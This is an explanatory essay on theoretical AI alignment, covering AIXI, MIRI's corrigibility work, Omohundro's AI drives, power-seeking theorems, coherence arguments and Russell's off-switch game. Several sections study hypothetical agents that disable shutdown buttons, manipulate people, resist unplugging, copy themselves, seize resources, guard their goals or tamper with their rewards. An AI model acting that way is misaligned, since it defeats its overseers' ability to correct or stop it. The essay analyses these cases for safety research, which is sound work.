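Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* starts from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) then makes it exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), over all computable environments *μ*

Here π is the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled so that no environment gives more than 1 in total. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ.

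Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess superbly but gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have brought rewards scores higher. A program that also looks ahead scores higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A program that considers only the next reward keeps resting at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move.

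AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. This is less impressive given that the measure derives from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter built to reflect AIXI's equations. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

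Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is a game in which answering yes has earned $10 every time so far. Yes is therefore the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot the player for saying it again. Like the story of the cargo door, this shows that a good choice can end badly, but it gives no reason to think that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

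### The choice of machine

A program's length also depends on the machine that runs it. If the first program in the example were one bit shorter on another universal machine, the odds would become 16 to 1. The expected rewards would be 0.94 for A and 0.59 for B, and AIXI would choose A.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters much less. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the bound on a predictor's errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

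Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" shows how badly AIXI can behave with the wrong prior, which is the set of weights it gives to hypotheses about its environment before it observes anything. A dogmatic prior can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. It gives a weight of 0.5 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates, and a weight of 0.05 to the ordinary mixture of hypotheses. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes can change its belief, held with probability 10/11, that deviating would end all reward. If the best possible future is worth 1, deviating is therefore worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

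As a result, AIXI with one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum on a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses another. Any computable policy can score close to the maximum with a machine chosen to suit it. One of AIXI's proven merits had been Pareto optimality, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds what it calls the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI, from acting at all.

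These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem. But they report that nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural universal Turing machine. AIXI therefore depends on built-in knowledge, and with the wrong machine it can fail like the dung beetle.

### MIRI's open problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with AI that might become smarter than people, used AIXI to separate solved theoretical problems from unsolved ones. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented its programme with six supporting papers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divides the problems into highly reliable agent designs, error tolerance and value specification. The first category covers realistic world-models, decision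 theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection".

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares explains the topic of world-models by imagining a universe that is a computer program with one function missing. The designer must supply an agent as that function, and the agent must learn what the whole program is. Solomonoff's theory describes ideal learning for a predictor outside the universe, but this agent is part of what the universe computes, so it is unclear even what ideal learning would mean.

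It is also hard to define goals in terms of a world-model. Suppose someone values only diamond, which consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to tell which part of an arbitrary program represents diamond. Even a working test for carbon could fail once the agent learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. AIXI avoids this problem only because it receives its reward as a number. Soares wants an agent whose goals are about the outside world, and such goals are much closer to the textbook's performance measure than AIXI's reward is.

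Soares illustrates the problem for decision theory with a tiny universe, written as a program, whose agent can output One, Two or Three to get a low, medium or high outcome respectively. The agent prefers the high outcome but has a faulty map, so it outputs Two and gets the medium one. Three looks like the better choice, but the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and will always output Two. Asking what would happen if it output Three therefore means supposing that a program does something it doesn't do. AIXI can compare actions freely because its own computation is not part of any program *q*. Soares writes that no satisfactory theory covers an agent whose computation is part of the program, even if the agent has full knowledge and unlimited computing power.

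Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. For example, someone might know every part of a complicated ball machine but have no time to work out where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it knows. Vingean reflection concerns agents that build improved versions of themselves and need grounds to trust reasoning more powerful than their own. Value specification is the problem of giving a system the right objectives, for example by having it learn them.

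### The shutdown button

The agenda's best-known paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), came out of the problem of error tolerance. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already described a person with a finger on a detonator in case an AI misbehaves. This only gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

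Suppose an agent's utility function gives 10 for finishing its work and 0 for being switched off, and there is an even chance someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5. If disabling it reduces utility by 1, disabling it has a utility of 9, so the agent disables it. Raising the utility of shutdown to 20 does not solve the problem, because the agent will then try to get someone to press the button.

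Utility indifference adds exactly enough compensation to give a press the same utility as no press, which is 10 in this example. The agent then has nothing to gain by preventing a press or causing one. But suppose the wire to the button is wearing out, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects 10 with or without a working button, so it leaves the wire alone. It also has no reason to build the shutdown behaviour into any new programs it writes.

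Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three conditions for such a switch: the agent should want to preserve it, and should want neither to prevent nor to cause its use. Compensation meets the second and third but not the first. Soares and colleagues report that none of the proposals they examined demonstrably meets all their requirements, and they leave the problem "wide-open". *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that the paper's results follow directly from expected-utility maximization; *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* finds no unusual assumptions about agents behind them. They therefore apply to any system that really does choose by the textbook's rule. (Russell later tried to change the agent's incentives by making it uncertain about its objective.)

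### What MIRI took from the textbook

A direct debt to Russell and Norvig is harder to document in MIRI's research than in Hutter's. Soares writes that all of MIRI's active research areas use von Neumann and Morgenstern's concept of rationality, and he recommends learning it from Wikipedia or their original book. He presents the modern field of AI as useful context for work that is mostly theoretical. MIRI's course list has included Russell and Norvig's textbook, near the bottom, but that doesn't show that the research grew out of the book.

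The textbook influenced MIRI most clearly through AIXI. Hutter cited the book for his framework, and MIRI then worked on what AIXI left out. MIRI's use of utility theory came separately, from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Soares says some people expect that researchers will eventually have to abandon their framework to build reliable agents, so MIRI treated it as the best available tool without assuming it was correct.

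### An ideal that no computer can run

One objection is that a theory of uncomputable agents is little help in understanding programs that people can run. Hutter replied in 2000 that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even if nobody can compute its answers. He later compared this to game-playing programs, which approximate a rule for perfect play that is too slow to follow.

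AIXI has been very hard to approximate. AIXItl considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle, and its computing time grows as t × 2^l. At 100 bits, which is very short for a useful program, 2^l is already about 10³⁰. A much rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, combined a prediction method from data compression with a search method that had done well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. This shows that AIXI has some practical use, but it is weak evidence about the ideal itself, because the program's success depended on the methods that replaced AIXI's incomputable sum over programs.

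Since nobody knew how future systems would work, MIRI chose to develop basic concepts that seemed likely to be useful whatever the design. Soares accepts that people often build things that work before they understand why, but considers this imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent. He also points out that some of the problems MIRI studies would remain even with unlimited computing power.

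That last point is the strongest part of MIRI's case, and it holds for both the button and the little universe with three actions. To apply it to a given machine, we must also assume that the machine chooses actions roughly as the ideal does. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids part of this difficulty by including the machine's limits in its definition of rationality.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, which was to take about half of MIRI's research time. MIRI called the older agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish the two. By 2019, Soares's guide directed software engineers to a separate engineering programme. According to a note from June 2022, MIRI was hiring less and had only lightly updated the guide since 2015.

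### Putting the agent inside its world

The 2019 update recommends Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) as the introduction to agent foundations. *Embedded Agency* drops several of AIXI's assumptions. AIXI exchanges signals with its environment through fixed channels and can hold complete models of that environment. A real agent has no sharp boundary around it and is smaller than the world that contains it. It may also need to reason about and improve itself, and its surroundings can damage or change it because it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

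Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes what goes wrong when the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute for that. The true environment is therefore missing from its hypotheses, so no amount of evidence can lead AIXI to it.

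In 2015, MIRI researchers proposed a remedy called reflective AIXI. They gave the hypotheses access to an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Agent and environment are then equally hard to compute, so the agent can have a correct model of a world that contains agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this idea, partly because a program can produce successive approximations that converge on the agent's behaviour. But they note a serious limitation, which is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

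Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler change called joint AIXI. Its hypotheses predict the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, as if one process generated both. They test it in about the easiest environment possible, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. Rescaling its beliefs so that the probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem in every deterministic environment, but whether this works in environments that involve chance remains an open question. An adversary would have to choose the sequences that cause the problem, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one when it picks its own actions.

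## The argument from utility maximization to instrumental goals

MIRI's work on the shutdown button starts from an agent that resists shutdown. In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general argument for expecting such agents. He claimed that sufficiently capable AI systems built for almost any purpose would protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else.

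### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, listed four "drives" of self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses the word for any tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so a drive doesn't require emotion or deliberate programming. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro predicts that even a chess-playing robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers are very careful.

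Omohundro starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Like Russell and Norvig, he leaves open how the system works internally. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that alters its goals will do lasting damage, so it has reason to study itself and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification. If they gave the system a revulsion to editing its own code, it could build a separate program to do the new computations.

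Explicit goals can conflict. A robot that should play both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other, and a utility function does this. Omohundro then relies on a strong version of the expected utility theorem, in which any agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His simplest case is an agent with circular preferences, like the person who paid three cents to end up where they started. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A system that can inspect itself could also find weaknesses nobody has exploited yet, and repair them if doing so takes few enough resources. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will approach the rational agent of economics. He took this agent from von Neumann's work, so he, like MIRI,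 drew mainly on one of the textbook's sources.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of chess games it will ever win. It can't win games after someone switches it off, so it acts to stay on. It gathers energy, matter, space and time because these help with almost any goal, and its utility function gives no weight to the people it takes them from. It also protects its utility function from change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes someone trying to make the robot play checkers as well. If the robot wins four games of chess a day and would win only two after the change, the change is a loss by its present utility function, even if the altered robot would score well by the new one.

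Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent's utility function might reward it for storing a different function. An agent with a very large function might delete the parts it never expects to use. Or, to deter rivals, an agent might add a visible desire to take revenge even when doing so uses up resources.

This argument depends on what the utility function measures. A robot whose utility depends only on the current board game has no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it afterwards. Omohundro also discusses "wireheading", a term that comes from rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. If the robot's utility is a number in its memory that records its wins, it can increase the number without winning. He recommends defining utility by what the designers want to happen in the world, which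 resembles the textbook's advice about performance measures. But survival and resources also help a robot achieve goals about the world.

### Many goals, the same means

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If this claim, called the orthogonality thesis, is right, we can't rely on a very intelligent robot to realize that chess isn't worth so much harm. The thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that all combinations are equally likely or that a goal is easy to build in.

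Bostrom's second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The thesis is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival and resources are the usual examples. Orthogonality allows for a highly intelligent machine with a trivial or harmful goal, and convergence is supposed to let us predict something about that machine's behaviour even if we don't know its goal.

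### Counting reward functions

"A wide range of goals" is vague. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made it exact by counting. They take an MDP, leave its rewards blank, and ask how many of the reward functions that could fill it in would make a given action optimal. (They also recall an example of Marvin Minsky's that Russell and Norvig had cited by 2009, in which an agent with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, people included, into computing resources.)

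Suppose an agent can enter end state A and stay there for ever, or go to a hub that leads to B, C or D, where it will also stay. Only the reward of the end state counts. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the largest reward. So:

P(hub is optimal) = P(max(R(B), R(C), R(D)) > R(A)) = 3/4

With 99 end states beyond the hub, the probability would be 0.99.

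Turner and colleagues' theorem does not need independent draws. Take any reward function and list all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. They call this list the function's orbit. They write "≥most" when, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the left side over the right as the reverse. Now let X and Y be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can bring about. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, meaning that one can turn Y into part of X by swapping pairs of states, and that neither set shares any states with the agent's other options. Then, for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future:

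P(X is optimal) ≥most P(Y is optimal)

In the example, X is {B, C, D} and Y is {A}. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes A best into one that makes B best, and different functions remain different after the swap. So at least as many functions favour the hub as favour A. This swap alone shows only that the hub's share is at least half, but the share is larger in the example because A can also swap rewards with C or D. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards, 18 favour the hub.

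Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of acting as well as possible from state *s*, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a POWER of 0.5, and the hub has 0.75, the average value of the best of three draws. But moving to a state with more POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3, but the first move is optimal for just a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest.

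If A is shutdown, an optimal agent avoids it for three quarters of the possible draws. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this, because shutdown is one outcome and staying on leads to several. Turner and colleagues find the same pattern in Pac-Man. Most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal not to die immediately, even if they don't resemble the real scoring rule.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0, only the next state matters, and A and the hub are equally likely to have the larger reward, so the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Turner and colleagues also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't see the full state. They only conjecture that farsighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power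 from others.

The result also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If A becomes nine such states with independent rewards, there are twelve end states, and the hub is optimal with probability only 3/12. Either designers could solve the problem by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

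This is a serious objection to using the 3/4 as a forecast, though the theorem still holds. Turner and colleagues had already noted that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones. If training reliably produces an agent that gives A the highest reward, the agent will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 possible assignments would have led it elsewhere. The theorem is more relevant when designers have little control over which goals a system acquires.

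### What the argument adds to the textbook's definition

To get from the textbook's rational agent to the chess robot, one has to add three things:

- The measure is inside the agent, which uses it to choose actions. In the textbook, it can belong entirely to an outside observer.
- The measure covers distant states of the world, such as all the games the robot will ever win. The textbook also allows measures that concern only the next output.
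- Planning is unrestricted. The agent can consider any action that would raise its score, including what it could do to its off switch, its owner and its own code. In the textbook, a designer may give the agent only a few actions and no model of anything else.

Russell and Norvig's square-root routine is rational by the textbook's definition but has none of Omohundro's drives. It doesn't try to stop anyone from switching off the calculator or to acquire a faster chip.

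The routine already contains a kind of measure. It improves its guess *z* until *z*² is close enough to the number entered, then stops. But this test compares only two numbers in memory, so nothing that happens to the calculator later can affect whether the current guess passes.

Suppose an engineer gave the routine a new measure, the total number of correct roots it will display over the next ten years. Being switched off would now lower its score. But if the routine can still only refine its guess and display it, it will behave as before. It has both a reason and the means to interfere with the switch only if it can also model the people around it and choose among actions that affect them. Even then, the best way to keep its owner from switching it off may be to calculate roots quickly and reliably.

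Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, dismisses Omohundro's idea, taking him to be describing AIs of the kind that already existed. But his claim was about "sufficiently powerful" systems that can act in the world and modify themselves. Ordinary chess programs lack these drives because they only search through legal moves, which don't include actions like hiding a power cable. So they show only that playing chess well does not require such a system.

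### Does a capable agent have to maximize utility?

Omohundro's argument also assumes that powerful systems will come to maximize expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long similarly argued that an agent that doesn't waste resources on circular trades should look as if it has a consistent utility function. People who write about AI safety call this a coherence argument.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes expected utility if its exact history of twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The theorem therefore can't show that a capable system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes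 that coherence arguments exclude no behaviour.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues for a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

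Another reply is that if developers score a system by the outcomes it achieves, going round in circles gets a low score, and training will tend to remove the tendencies that cause it. Training would also remove a preference for an exact sequence of twitches. This is a good reason to expect some trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train systems and only a little on the expected utility theorem. It also applies less to a system trained on something other than distant outcomes.

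Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about fifteen years, authors had written that theorems prove an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use bets that guarantee a loss, do involve them but restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that can't be improved in one situation without doing worse in another, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

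Completeness, called orderability in the Kutztown slides, allows only preference or indifference between two options. Thornley describes a third possibility, the preferential gap. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences. The old argument that an agent has to choose something doesn't rule out such gaps, because an agent with a gap can choose arbitrarily.

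Someone might try to exploit the gap by letting the person either take the egg plus a dollar or go on to choose between the album and the egg alone. The person doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, so they might go on. They don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so they might then take the egg and lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has turned down the egg plus a dollar takes the album. If their strict preferences are transitive and they know in advance which trades are coming, the policy protects them from every scheme of this kind and never makes them act against a preference.

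Thornley traces the mistaken claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which presents the expected utility theorem as a result about vulnerability but overlooks the completeness and continuity axioms. One commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a theorem. But the example of the egg and the album shows how an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing utility, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who claims that it can't.

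Preferential gaps alone don't remove the drives. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still prefer having either to being off, which would give it a reason to stay on. But if the gap lay between shutting down and carrying on, small differences would not create a preference either way, whereas Armstrong's proposal for the shutdown button needed exactly the right compensation. Thornley's point therefore matters for design, because it means that a capable agent may not have to be a utility maximizer.

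### From useful goals to dangerous ones

Even if power would help with nearly any goal, agents may not pursue it at every opportunity. Thorstad writes that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that some things are useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most statements of instrumental convergence support only the first.

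According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* finds that very few goals are convergent under modest constraints on what an artificial agent might desire. Gallow finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open. But disempowering people could close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and a tendency to keep an option is weaker than a tendency to make it as secure as possible.

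Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favourable to the thesis. He finds "at least an element of truth" in it but thinks it may not predict much, because which of two options gives an agent more power often depends on its goals. For example, a laboratory gives more power to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and a fleet of ships gives more to one that wants to move grain. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the thesis is hard for either side to test, because it predicts less about limited systems, which people can study safely, than about systems too powerful to test safely.

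Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI avoids the dispute about coherence. In Thorstad's restatement, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
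4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each were 80 per cent likely, the conclusion would be about 26 per cent likely.

None of the premises requires a utility function. An agentic system, in roughly Carlsmith's sense, uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans, and it can have instrumental goals without maximizing anything. STRIPS made reaching *c* a subgoal only because the robot had to be there to push box 2. It would have done the same with "the robot is switched on" if its action descriptions had listed that as a precondition and included an action to achieve it. This version of the argument therefore keeps the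 internal goal and broad planning from Omohundro's argument but drops the claim that capable systems must come to maximize expected utility.

The argument then depends more on the premise about alignment. Thorstad accepts that systems will be misaligned to some degree, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned, and it threatens nobody. The argument requires goals so distorted that a system would accept disempowering humanity to achieve them. Existing examples of misaligned goals are far less distorted. Developers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

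Thorstad adds that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task with real tools, because a system can describe the right action and still choose by a different standard.

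## Russell's revision: machines unsure of their objective

Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it is certain that only winning games matters. It therefore can't take an attempt to unplug it as a sign that it is doing something wrong. Russell had built a textbook around machines that pursue the objective people give them, and he came to think that the mistake was making them certain of that objective. In his alternative, the machine tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing in advance what that utility is.

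Russell came to this revision slowly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the 1995 textbook closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that in 2014, on the Paris metro on his way to a choir rehearsal, Russell decided that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience. That left the question of how a machine could know what people want. The article adds that a few months later, in a conversation with Nick Bostrom, he saw that a method he had proposed in 1998 might answer it.

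### Working out a goal from behaviour

A reinforcement learning program starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. An inverse reinforcement learning program instead observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximizes. Andrew Ng and Russell set out three ways of doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two require the agent's complete policy, and the third needs only a sample of its behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested using the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to study what natural systems optimize, neither of which had much to do with keeping machines under control.

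Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer the right one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell observed this in 1998, and that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A commuter who walks past the nearest station to the next one may want the exercise or a cheaper fare, or may dislike the stairs. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function but doesn't guarantee finding the commuter's real reasons.

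The method also assumes that people act optimally. Russell later gave the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

### What Russell changed and what he kept

According to Quanta Magazine, Russell's book sums up the new approach in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

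In the first chapter of the textbook's fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig similarly criticize what they call the standard model, in which people supply the objective, as "probably not the right model in the long run". It suits chess, where the objective comes with the game. But a self-driving car told to put safety above everything would stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. The designer has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how much it may shake its passenger, and all of this is hard to settle beforehand.

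By 2022, Russell was calling the standard model "a mistake". He thinks its definition of intelligence is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but not for machines, which should pursue ours.

Russell keeps most of the theory. His machine still maximizes expected utility, and he still describes preferences as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, as rankings of lotteries over complete futures. But the utility function now belongs to a person, and the machine has only a probability distribution over what that function might be. In one respect this returns to the textbook's second chapter, where the performance measure lies outside the agent. AIXI receives its score as an input and could gain by tampering with it, whereas Russell's machine would gain nothing by faking evidence of a person's approval, because the fake would leave the person no better off.

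The rest of the textbook changed less. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig put a section called "Unknown Preferences" at the end of the chapter on simple decisions, and one on apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning in a later chapter. The chapters on search, planning and Markov decision processes kept their familiar subjects. Russell has since written that researchers need to rebuild each of these areas without assuming that the objective is known.

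### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a robot shouldn't just watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watches its owner in the morning will infer a desire for coffee and then want coffee for itself, when it should want the owner to have some. Second, watching is a poor way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to show the robot where the spare supplies are.

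They therefore describe a game for two players, a person and a robot, which Russell now calls an assistance game. It has the parts of an MDP, with a separate set of actions for each player. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person cares about. Both players receive this reward, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the person's actions.

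Because both players want the same thing, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. The robot assumes that she chooses whatever is worth most on her own turn. If she makes two staples, it concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. She does better by making one of each whenever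 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then had to find the rewarding places itself. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the robot learned more from an instructive one that also visited the other good area. Over 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations gave better results on all three measures. The demonstrator was a program, so the simulations show what a good teacher would do, not necessarily what people do.

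### The off-switch game

Russell's main argument for uncertainty comes from a smaller game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which, and the robot doesn't.

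| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot defers because the person's decision carries information about her utility. It gets no special reward for obedience, and it doesn't need the exactly calculated compensation that Armstrong's indifference proposal required.

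Uncertainty alone would not be enough. An agent in an ordinary MDP that is unsure of its reward function can average the possible functions and act exactly as if that average were its known reward. Here the average value of the action is −2, so a robot that could learn nothing more would switch itself off. A switch that worked at random would not change this. If the power failed half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would have an expected value of −1, which is still worse than switching itself off.

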